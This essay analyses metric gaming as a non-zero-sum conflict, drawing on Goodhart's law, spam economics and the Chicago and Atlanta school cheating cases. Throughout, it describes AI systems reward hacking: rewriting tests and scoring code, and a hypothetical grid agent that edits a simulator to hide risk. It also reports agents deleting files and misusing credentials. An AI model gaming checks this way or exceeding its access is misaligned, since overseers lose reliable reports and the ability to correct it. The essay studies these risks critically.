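# Non-zero-sum adversaries and the damage done by gaming a metric

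## Metrics, the people who set them and those who game them

Gaming a metric means raising a measured quantity in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measurement. People do it wherever a number decides who gets money, a place or a promotion. AI systems do it too, because developers train them by scoring their output. Most of those who game a metric bear no ill will towards whoever is harmed. For example, a spammer wants sales, and a pupil with a stolen answer sheet wants a grade. In terms borrowed from game theory, such an agent is a non-zero-sum adversary, meaning that its aims partly conflict with someone else's but it gains nothing from that person's loss as such.

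Writers on AI safety disagree about how reassuring this is. One hopeful argument is that the damage is a side effect and has a limit. The main reply is that a capable enough gamer would benefit from protecting its reward from anyone who might take it away, and that doing so could cause great harm without any ill will.

An education ministry wants children to leave school able to read, do arithmetic and think. It cannot observe this directly in a million children, so it sets an exam and ranks schools by the results. The ministry is what economists call the principal, the party that sets the measure and bears the loss when someone games it. The exam score is the metric, or proxy. The true objective is what the ministry wants, whether or not anyone measures it. A teacher who drills past papers all spring and drops whatever the exam leaves out is a gamer, though perhaps only a partial one, because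 some of the drilling also teaches. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by the AI developer Anthropic, uses this same habit of "teaching to the test" to introduce a related problem in language models.

Reinforcement learning, a common stage in training language models, is a parallel case. The model produces many answers to a task, a scoring procedure gives each a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The developer is the principal and the reward is the metric. Typical proxies include user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a set of automatic tests, which stands in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well by means its designers did not intend.

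*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fairly innocent example. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" style that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward unintentionally gave answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than answers to the same problem without them. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy style accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two thirds of all goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to answers outside that style.

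Other cases look more like cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the independent evaluator METR, describes models that raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for exploits like these, which target the reward or the measuring mechanism. The goblins are a borderline case under that definition. The broader term, specification gaming, means meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. NIST, the US standards agency, took the position in late 2025 that a test's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent. One can therefore call a system a gamer without first settling whether it wants the reward or has any wants at all.

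### Goodhart's law and its four types

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The best-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

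El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how often the metric is wildly wrong.

It also leaves open why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and a follow-up post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, illustrates three of them with basketball:

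- In regressional Goodhart, whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so a coach who picks players by height alone will pass over better players who are shorter.
- In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk.
- In causal Goodhart, someone acts on one of two correlated things and the other does not move, because the action bypasses whatever links them: practising basketball makes nobody taller.
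- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with goals of its own causes the measure and the goal to come apart.

Regressional, extremal and causal failures can happen to a principal acting alone, but adversarial failure requires a second party with some skill. For a while, AI researchers thought their models lacked that skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when training optimizes a model heavily against an imperfect reward, set adversarial failure aside because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". Less than three years later, METR published examples of models rewriting the code that scored them.

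### Agents with goals of their own

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial type into two forms. In the first, the agent pursues a goal it already had and exploits the principal's metric in the process. In the second, the principal (they say "regulator") rewards the agent according to the metric, which gives the agent a new goal.

They link the first form to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the process it was supposed to monitor. Their model has two lines:

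$$M_R = G_R + X$$

$$M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The regulator's metric equals the regulator's goal plus X, a quantity the regulator does not care about. The agent's metric equals the agent's goal multiplied by X. The agent moves first, knowing which metric the regulator will use, and keeps the cases where the agent's metric is high. The regulator then selects from those cases.

An example shows how the multiplication works. Suppose a recruiter sends candidates to a firm that hires on a written test, and the score reflects ability ($G_R$) plus a knack for puzzles ($X$). The recruiter wants jobs for personal friends ($G_A$). The product of $X$ and $G_A$ is high when both are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so the recruiter puts forward friends who are very good at puzzles and strangers who are very bad at them. The list looks fair because it need not contain more friends than strangers.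 But when the firm runs its test, the friends get the top scores because they are good at puzzles. The firm also learns less about ability than it used to, because the candidates differ more in puzzle skill, which now explains more of the spread in scores.

This is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean when they write that the correlation between $G_A$ and $M_A$ is zero over all the cases and positive among those the regulator selects. The correlation over all the cases is zero only if X averages zero. The agent's filter achieves nothing by itself and works by exploiting the regulator's filter.

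*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also uses Campbell's name, applying the term "Campbell regime" to cases where an agent degrades the evaluation itself by making its output harder to assess. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that a principal who responds by improving the evaluation may then fail to keep up with the agent.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the form with payment the cobra effect. They write it as $G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$, meaning that after the regulator steps in, the agent's goal is its original goal plus the regulator's metric. In the story behind the name, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward. The breeders had found a cause of dead cobras that the authorities had overlooked. In a "non-causal" version, the agent changes no causes and only selects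 very hard, as a school would if it earned money by its exam average and admitted only children who test well.

The story is doubtful. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "supposed situation", and The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found little historical evidence for it. The most thorough check is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, for which the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched old newspapers and government files. The Madras Presidency began to pay two annas per venomous snake in 1872, and within a year the monthly count rose from 74 to 425,057. When the government cut the bounty in 1873, a newspaper repeated an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but doubted it in the same sentence because the scrubland held so many wild ones. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding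 was "highly improbable". Its secretary traced the rumour to people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched. The Friends of Snakes Society found no breeding operation and no prosecution. Its search cannot quite rule the story out, because the group has an interest in the matter and most of its records concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, while the popular version is set in Delhi. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" only in 2001.

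A better-documented case comes from Hanoi, where the French colonial government paid one cent per rat's tail in 1902. Officials began to notice live rats without tails. The catchers had cut off the tails and let the rats go so they could breed.

Neither form of adversarial Goodhart requires the agent to want to harm the regulator, as the formulas show. What the Campbell agent maximises does not include the regulator's goal, $G_R$. In the cobra formula, $G_R$ enters only through the metric and with a plus sign, so the agent has a reason to help to the extent that the metric still tracks the goal. An agent that wanted to hurt the regulator would have $-G_R$ in its goal.

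### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum adversaries

A conflict is zero-sum when the two parties' gains and losses cancel in every possible outcome, so that $U_A = -U_P$, where $U_A$ is the agent's payoff and $U_P$ the principal's. The agent's best outcome is then the principal's worst, and no bargain can help them both. Chess is zero-sum if the players care only about the result. In a non-zero-sum conflict, gains and losses don't always cancel, and the two sides may well agree that some outcomes are worse than others.

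*Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) defines a purely zero-sum "suppressive adversary", whose payoff is the gap between how well a system could do and how well it does. Because the ideal stays fixed, the adversary gains whatever the victim loses. The paper puts spammers in a different class, adversaries who have a separate goal and try to evade detection while they pursue it.

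Mathematical models of spam and fraud do not all make this distinction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) sets the defender's loss from an attack, including spam, equal to the attacker's gain. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) give the spammer and the filter costs that are "not necessarily antagonistic". This seems more realistic, since a spammer earns nothing from the minute someone spends deleting a message.

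Fraud is harder to classify. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a fraudster's gain is the defender's loss or a fraction of it. This is true of the transaction in a simple theft, where the thief gains a hundred pounds and the bank loses a hundred. But the thief has no stake in the bank being poorer, and would not mind if it gained a hundred pounds from another source the next day.

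This suggests sorting cases by asking whether the agent would still want the principal to lose if its own reward were the same either way. "Reward" has to mean what the agent gets for itself, such as money or marks. If it includes a saboteur's pleasure in the damage, the question has no answer. The test also works for victims who never set a metric, such as competitors.

| Agent | What it is after | Wants the loss if its own reward is unchanged? | Part the loss plays |
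|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Sales | No | By-product |
| Cobra breeder | The bounty | No | By-product |
| Cheating pupil | A grade | No | By-product |
| Saboteur acting from hatred | The damage | Yes | The aim itself |
| Extortionist | A payment | No | Means, usually as a threat |
| Rival firm | Customers | Usually no | By-product, sometimes a means |
| Short seller | Profit from a falling share price | No | Means, if the seller causes the fall |

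Only the saboteur counts as a zero-sum adversary, and a saboteur who works for a fee does not. Whether a rival firm counts depends on the market. If the number of customers is fixed, each one it wins is one its competitor loses, but most firms would be just as happy to get new customers from elsewhere. A firm may also make a competitor's ruin part of its plan, by selling below cost to bankrupt it and then raising prices.

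The extortionist and the short seller matter most for the argument about AI, because they answer "no" and can still do deliberate harm. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Most only forecast the fall, but any of them would gain by causing it. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* gives the related example of traders who trick others into buying or selling and then profit from the price change. The extortionist looks for whatever the victim dreads most, just as a zero-sum adversary would, because the worst threat brings in the most money. A "no" in the table therefore doesn't limit the size of the harm, but it does mean that the adversary's interest in harm ends at some point. The extortionist would rather take the money and do nothing, and a short seller who has bought the shares back no longer cares what happens to the company. A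 saboteur who acts from hatred never reaches that point, because he counts anything that makes the victim better off as a loss.

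## The argument that a gamer's damage is incidental and bounded

A spammer or a cheating pupil would be just as content if nobody lost anything, and one can build a hopeful argument about AI on that fact. What follows is a reconstruction. No single writer states the argument whole, and some of those who supply a piece of it would reject the conclusion. It has four premises:

1. Motive: the gamer values its reward and is indifferent to the principal's loss.
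2. Divergence: the action that earns the most reward is seldom the action that does the most harm.
3. Bound: the gamer damages only what it uses up in raising the metric.
4. Correction: the principal notices the gaming and repairs the metric before the losses mount.

The conclusion is that the damage is a side effect with a ceiling, and that a principal can live with it.

Suppose an AI agent fixes software, and its reward depends on how its code does in automated tests. It has three options. The last column compares each option with having no agent, so zero would mean the agent made no difference.

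| Action | Reward to the agent | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work: mend the fault | 6 | +10 |
| Gaming: rewrite the tests so that they pass | 10 | −2 |
| Sabotage: delete the code | 1 | −50 |

The gamer rewrites the tests because no other action gives it a reward of 10, and this leaves the principal 2 worse off than with no agent. A zero-sum adversary considers only the principal's payoff, shown in the last column, so it deletes the code, which leaves the principal 50 worse off.

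The argument's reassurance depends more on the divergence premise than on the motive premise. The gamer spares the code only because deleting it earns a low reward. If the reward for deletion rose from 1 to 11, as might happen if a missing program produced no failed tests, the same gamer would delete the code with the same indifference. The argument also needs the correction premise, because the table covers only one round. If the agent rewrites the tests every day and the principal loses 2 each time, the principal has lost 50 by the twenty-fifth day, as much as from one act of sabotage.

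### How often the best-paid action is the worst one

A crude model gives some idea of how much the divergence between reward and harm can support the argument. Suppose an agent can take n actions, and their ranking by reward is independent of their ranking by harm. The gamer takes the action with the highest reward. The chance that this is also the most harmful action is 1/n, which is a third for three actions and one in a thousand for a thousand. A zero-sum adversary always picks the most harmful action.

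But if the rankings are independent, the gamer's choice is a random draw from the principal's point of view. Where $v_i$ is the value of action i to the principal, the expected result is the plain average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

For the three actions above, the average is (10 − 2 − 50)/3 = −14, which is seven times the loss from rewriting the tests. For some other lists of actions, the average is much worse. If 900 out of 1,000 actions would ruin the principal, the gamer picks the worst one only once in a thousand tries but still ruins the principal nine times in ten. Greater capability may not help, because it gives the agent more actions to choose from. Each new action lowers 1/n, the chance of picking the worst one, but if most of the new actions are destructive, the average falls too.

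*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a case of this kind in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A designer's world is a grid a thousand cells long, wide and high, each cell can hold any of 440 kinds of block, and a player has spent a long time building a city there. Filling every cell at random would destroy the city and almost certainly put nothing of value in its place. The designer, who has a phobia of spiders, would find a city of spider-shaped buildings even worse than no city, but random blocks would almost never form one. The designer would therefore lose nearly everything but still be far from the worst outcome.

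Real metrics are usually better than a random draw in ordinary conditions, because principals choose measures that tend to correlate with what they want. A weak gamer, who can only do fairly ordinary things, should therefore do less harm than the average suggests. A strong gamer can take unusual actions for which the metric may be only weakly related to value (extremal Goodhart), so treating it as a random draw may be about right in those cases.

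### Whether a nearly right goal is safe enough

The odds would be much better if the agent's goals were close to the principal's. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks they might be. She lists gaps in the usual case for expecting superhuman AI to be catastrophic, and says some of them can probably be filled.

One part of that case is that human value is "fragile". If an AI's goal leaves out a single ingredient, such as boredom, the future it prefers might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace doubts that machine learning makes this sort of mistake. Programs that have learned from photographs hardly ever leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. She also points out that people's values differ, so an AI whose values differed from yours only as much as other people's do would leave you no worse off, in expectation, than if those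 people decided the future. She says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two trains approach a railway junction and an agent controls two switches. The humans want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

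| Setting of the switches | Value to the humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn, and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three settings out of four, but it will still crash the trains. It doesn't want to hurt anyone, so the motive premise holds, but the divergence premise fails completely. Cross and colleagues also prove that in any world with finitely many states, if the humans value the states differently but rate none as perfect, only a check that rules out every disagreement will keep out all agents of this kind.

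The proof shows which agents could pass a check, but it doesn't show how many would. For a rough estimate, suppose training misjudges one of the four settings, picked at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the misjudged setting is the crash and its new value is above 0.9. The probability of that is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. Three times in four, the agent still sends both trains straight on.

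The result is different for a bigger junction. Suppose it has 1,000 settings, of which 900 cause a crash and none is worth more than 0.9 to the humans, and training misjudges 100 of them at random in the same way. At least one of the 100 will almost certainly get a value above 0.9. The agent picks the setting with the highest value, and about nine times in ten that setting causes a crash, even though the agent was right about 90% of the settings.

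Grace could fairly object that these are not slight differences, since the agent rates some disasters as near-perfect. If its values are never off by more than ε, then the outcome it likes best is at most 2ε worse for the humans than their own favourite. With an ε of 0.1, the railway agent might delay train 2 but could never prefer the crash. So the disagreement is about whether training leaves small errors everywhere or a few very large ones. An agent that searches hard for the highest value will tend to find the large errors. A program that produces typical faces doesn't search like that, so the noses are weaker evidence than they look.

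It is also doubtful that much of this applies to a gamer, because Grace has in mind an AI that has learned human values slightly wrong. A gamer wants its reward, and a test score or user rating leaves out most of what the principal cares about.

### Four claims about the loss

Four claims about the damage a gamer does are easy to confuse: that the gamer does not aim at it, that it is less than the maximum, that it has an upper limit, and that it is small. A principal needs the last claim, which does not follow from any of the others.

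A loss that nobody aims at can be very large. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Outages fall and the scores stay good, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, which the agent never aimed to cause.

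A loss can be catastrophic even if it could have been greater. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues use the common analogy of people who cut down a rainforest. These people intend no harm to the animals that live there, and the animals would fare much worse if people set out to torture them, but losing the forest is still a catastrophe for the animals.

A limit on the damage can be too high to be useful. Shareholders in a limited company can lose no more than they invested, but those who invested everything they own can still lose all of it.

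The other claims are also independent of one another. The railway agent does as much harm as it can without aiming to do any. A pupil who lets down a teacher's tyres out of spite intends the harm but does only a little. A gamer that always does a tenth of the damage within its power never does the maximum, but its damage has no upper limit if its power keeps growing.

Much theoretical work on AI compares an agent's performance with the best possible, and some of it with the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues argue that neither comparison can tell a nuisance from a disaster, and propose two other reference points. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is what the designer gets from a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences, such as the Minecraft world of random blocks.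 For any η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might leave the designer with 99.9, which is 0.001-catastrophic. An agent that leaves the designer with 10 is 0.9-catastrophic, because it has removed nine tenths of the baseline's advantage over a random world. The formula does not include the worst possible outcome, so avoiding that outcome does not make an agent count as less catastrophic.

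On this scale, the gamer from the software example looks less harmless than it did beside the saboteur, because it left the principal at −2, below the baseline of zero. Whether that loss is closer to a broken vase or a lost city depends on the orthogonal value, which the payoff table doesn't include.

### What a gamer uses up

The premise that the damage is bounded sounds right for familiar cases of gaming a metric. A pupil who has stolen an answer sheet doesn't need anything else from the school, and a spammer doesn't need the recipient's house.

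The classic short reply is that an AI need not hate you to hurt you. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could make some of them out of your atoms, so it gives something up by leaving you alive. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the living world contains a great deal of energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the same general worry, that an AI pursues a goal that doesn't capture what people intended and causes a catastrophe as a by-product.

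This reply challenges the bound. It does not dispute the motive premise, since the paperclip maker is indifferent to people, or divergence, since a torturer could do worse than turn people into paperclips. Strictly speaking, the paperclip maker even keeps to the bound, because it damages only what it uses. But it can use everything that people need to stay alive, so a limit set by the gamer's needs is reassuring only if the gamer needs little.

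Whether a gamer's needs are modest depends on whether more resources bring more reward. An agent rewarded for each paperclip can always use more steel, but a pupil who has scored 100 out of 100 has no use for a second answer sheet, although he might still try to stop anyone from cancelling the mark.

Grace also argues that an agent has reason to alter the world drastically only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so she sees limited commercial demand for AI systems with very long-term goals. She allows that such goals might arise in training anyway. She also thinks that many useful systems may pursue a goal only in familiar ways. A system that tries to make Walmart profitable might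 forecast sales and plan strategy without considering nanotechnology that manipulates everybody's brains.

These seem good reasons to expect that many gamers won't gather vast resources, but weaker reasons to expect little damage, because a gamer can break things it doesn't need to consume. The railway agent only has to throw two switches. The grid agent edits some thresholds and a simulator, which takes almost no resources and no long-term plan. To cover such cases, the bound premise would have to count everything the gamer alters or removes to get its reward, including the safeguards, which would make it a much weaker bound.

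### Whether the principal repairs the metric in time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that harm will be limited mainly because people will correct systems that misbehave. They consider a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, which would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. Organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has done well at less critical ones, so a system that lacks common sense should fail long before it can do great harm. Some AI models already deceive their evaluators to some degree, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also make deception easier to detect.

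They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements would settle which. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues against their view that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning the systems' goals, and against their treatment of speculative risks as a separate class with low priority.

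Little in this defence depends on the gamer being indifferent. Narayanan and Kapoor want fail-safes, automatic circuit breakers and a rule that each system gets only the access it needs, all of which would hamper a hostile system too. They also discuss gamers in particular, using the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They think agents designed in that way will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world.

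That was a reasonable guess in April 2025, but it fits later systems less well. The models that METR found rewriting their own tests were among the most capable at the time. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that sometimes delete files, use credentials they shouldn't or violate security boundaries in order to succeed at a difficult task. The writer has seen this only occasionally, though others report it too. A few deleted files are a modest loss that nobody aimed at, which fits the hopeful argument. But these systems are in ordinary use, so whatever tests they passed did not remove the behaviour, and it has not led to immediate shutdown.

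Grace offers an economic reason why it might not. Buyers will tolerate a system's side effects as long as the system is worth having on balance. They will probably tolerate more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. Correction then stops well before the damage is gone.

It also works slowly when the damage is hard to trace, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show. When a self-driving car crashes, people can see fairly easily what went wrong and whom to blame, and the company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo. People blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. The electricity company's damage would be even harder to trace, because its agent has altered the simulator that should have given the warning.

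Marklund and colleagues accept much of the case for correction. They write that most examples of reward hacking so far are benign, and that designers can typically fix the problem by changing the objective. They expect this to change as AI systems become far more capable, and prove theorems about when it would. In their view, no particular failure is inevitable, because a designer who has identified it can usually rule it out. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance, so the designer will first meet some of them in practice. This is tolerable when the failure is a boat going round in circles, but the electricity company might learn of its failure from a blackout.

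## What spam, test cheating and emissions cheating have cost

People gamed metrics long before AI systems did, and researchers have tried to measure the damage in a few cases. Spammers, teachers who alter exam papers and the carmaker Volkswagen all wanted something other than the harm they caused, so the motive premise is fairly safe for them. Their cases are a better test of the other two claims, that a gamer damages only what it uses up and that the principal puts things right in time.

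### Spam

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers, and of the merchants who advertise through them, at about $200 million. The costs to others are therefore about 100 times the gain, a figure that Rao and Reiley call the externality ratio. (An externality is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it.)

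Most of the cost is people's time. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, explains the arithmetic in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). Rao and Reiley assume that a message that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with, and they value time at $25 an hour. That comes to about 3.5 cents a message, so the $14 billion annual cost of people's time implies roughly 400 billion messages. (Gans gives the number as 900,000 a day, but this must be a slip, because so few would cost only about $11 million a year.) The other $6.5 billion or so, a little under a third of the total, is the cost of the technology for dealing with spam.

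Gans doubts the five-second estimate. He asked around and got an answer closer to one second, which cuts the time cost to $2.8 billion and makes defence about 70% of the remaining total. He also puts spammers' revenue at about $300 million. Together, these changes lower the ratio of costs to revenue to about 30 to 1. The defence figure is uncertain too, partly because some of that money is income for security firms, which Gans compares to arms dealers who would lose business if the war ended.

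The published ratio also compares American costs with worldwide revenue. If the costs are only American, the true ratio is higher, because the estimate leaves out time wasted in other countries. But a passage of the paper that the magazine New Statesman quotes gives $20 billion as the worldwide cost, in which case both figures are worldwide. A mismatch doesn't inflate the ratio in either case.

In a May 2012 draft, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the ratio of costs imposed on others to private gain for spam at three times that for car theft and at least 100 times that for pollution from cars. If spam costs others $100 for each dollar the spammer gains, a car thief costs others about $33 for each dollar gained, and a driver's pollution costs others at most about $1 for each dollar of benefit. The comparison is only approximate because the draft counts the spammer's gain as profit, whereas the published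 version uses revenue.

The ratio is so high because the spammer pays almost nothing to send a message. If 400 billion messages bring in $200 million, each one earns about a twentieth of a cent, while its reader loses 3.5 cents' worth of time. A spammer who had to pay for that time would stop. In a sense the bound premise holds, because spammers damage only the few seconds of attention that each message uses. But they use an enormous amount of attention in total because they don't have to pay for it.

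In principle, email users could pay spammers $300 million a year to stop and still save billions, which would leave both sides better off. No such deal is possible with a zero-sum adversary. But the payments would probably attract new spammers, as the bounty in the cobra story attracted breeders.

Spammers have mostly resisted correction by evading it. Rao and Reiley describe a long contest with email providers, in which spammers moved to botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and hired people abroad to get past security checks. They estimate that without the filters, users would receive 100 times as much spam and the loss would exceed $1 trillion a year, though they don't mean this literally, because most people would give up on email first. Gans concludes that the $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of having email that strangers can use. The defenders' spending therefore limits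 the loss, and there is no sign that the spammers' modest needs would have limited it otherwise.

More recent figures cover cybercrime as a whole. Clayton (2020), who worked on surveys of its cost in 2012 and 2019, says the first found that purely online crimes cost about 10 cents a person, while defence against online crime cost about $100. The second reached "pretty much the same result", although *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that about half of all property crime had moved online by then. The defence spending covers much more than spam, so these figures can't replace Rao and Reiley's ratio, but they do suggest that it isn't an outlier. One botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world was probably spending more than a billion dollars a year on spam prevention.

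### Cheating teachers in Chicago

The cost of test cheating is harder to estimate than that of spam, but there is good evidence of how common cheating can be. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. Their estimate draws on every pupil's answer to every question on the city's standard test from 1993 to 2000.

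One sign is a jump in a class's scores followed by a slump, because pupils whose teacher has altered their answers haven't learned anything that will help them a year later. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

$$\text{SCORE} = (\text{rank}_t)^2 + (1 - \text{rank}_{t+1})^2$$

where t is the year of the test. A class with the largest gain in the city one year and the smallest the next gets a 2. A class in the middle both years gets 0.5.

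The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the same run of questions on many answer sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt also looked for classes whose answers were unusually alike, either in general or only on certain questions, and for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

A class can have suspicious answers, or a jump in scores followed by a slump, without any cheating. The two signs are only weakly related across most classes, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, jumps followed by slumps suddenly become common. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes would show both signs if the weak relationship also held among the most suspicious classes, and treated the excess as cheating. This gave 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms, depending on where they set the cut-offs.

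In spring 2002 the city let them check by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table shows pupils' gains since spring 2001, as measured by each test. The figures are for reading, except in the last row, which combines reading and mathematics. The citywide average gain in reading was 14.3.

| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary exam | Gain on the retest |
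|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Poor teaching, probably hidden by cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats lost their whole advantage over the rest of the city, while the apparently good teachers kept theirs. This is strong evidence that the method finds real cheating, but it also misses a lot. When Jacob and Levitt altered answer sheets to test it, changing three answers for a quarter of a class got the class flagged only 4% of the time.

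The details fit a gamer who cares only about the reward. Teachers who cheated were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores didn't count in the official results. Cheating also rose in weak classes after 1996, when the city began to put schools on probation for low reading scores and to hold back pupils who failed. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy added 0.43 percentage points to the chance of cheating on a given test, and the rule about holding pupils back added about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Stronger classes, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. The threat alone was enough, since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

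Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary precautions, like those used for American university entrance exams, could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. The city used the retests to start disciplinary action against a number of staff. This roughly fits the correction premise, but it depended on a school system willing to look for cheating.

### The cover-up in Atlanta

Atlanta's school system was unwilling to look for cheating. In 2010 the governor of Georgia appointed three special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, who conducted more than 2,100 interviews. Their June 2011 report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, found cheating on the 2009 state test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. It identified 178 educators as involved, 82 of whom confessed.

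The main statistical evidence was a count of wrong answers that someone had erased and changed to right ones. The state flagged a class if its count was more than three standard deviations from the norm. It flagged more than a fifth of the classes in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, but in only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. The next year, with the press watching and state monitors in some schools, the worst school's share of flagged classes fell from 89.5% to 4%.

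School staff who cheated gained surprisingly little money. Staff at a school that met 70% of its targets got bonuses of between $50 and $2,000 each, which Wilson and colleagues thought gave them little incentive to cheat. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, received tens of thousands of dollars over the years. Fear mattered more than money. Hall replaced 90% of the principals while in charge, and one principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her pupils' scores were low.

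The pupils lost much more. Education Week (2011) reported that, according to state officials, the inflated scores had led to thousands of children being refused remedial teaching they were entitled to. No teacher needed those children to go without help, but the scores that protected teachers were also used to decide who got extra lessons, so children given a false pass missed out. Nobody seems to have put a figure on this loss, which would be hard to measure because it consists of whatever those children failed to learn.

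The district based each year's targets on the previous year's results, so false scores also raised the next target, and staff had to cheat more to reach it. The teachers may have wanted only to keep their jobs, but this required more cheating every year. A gamer with a limited goal therefore may not stop after a limited amount of gaming.

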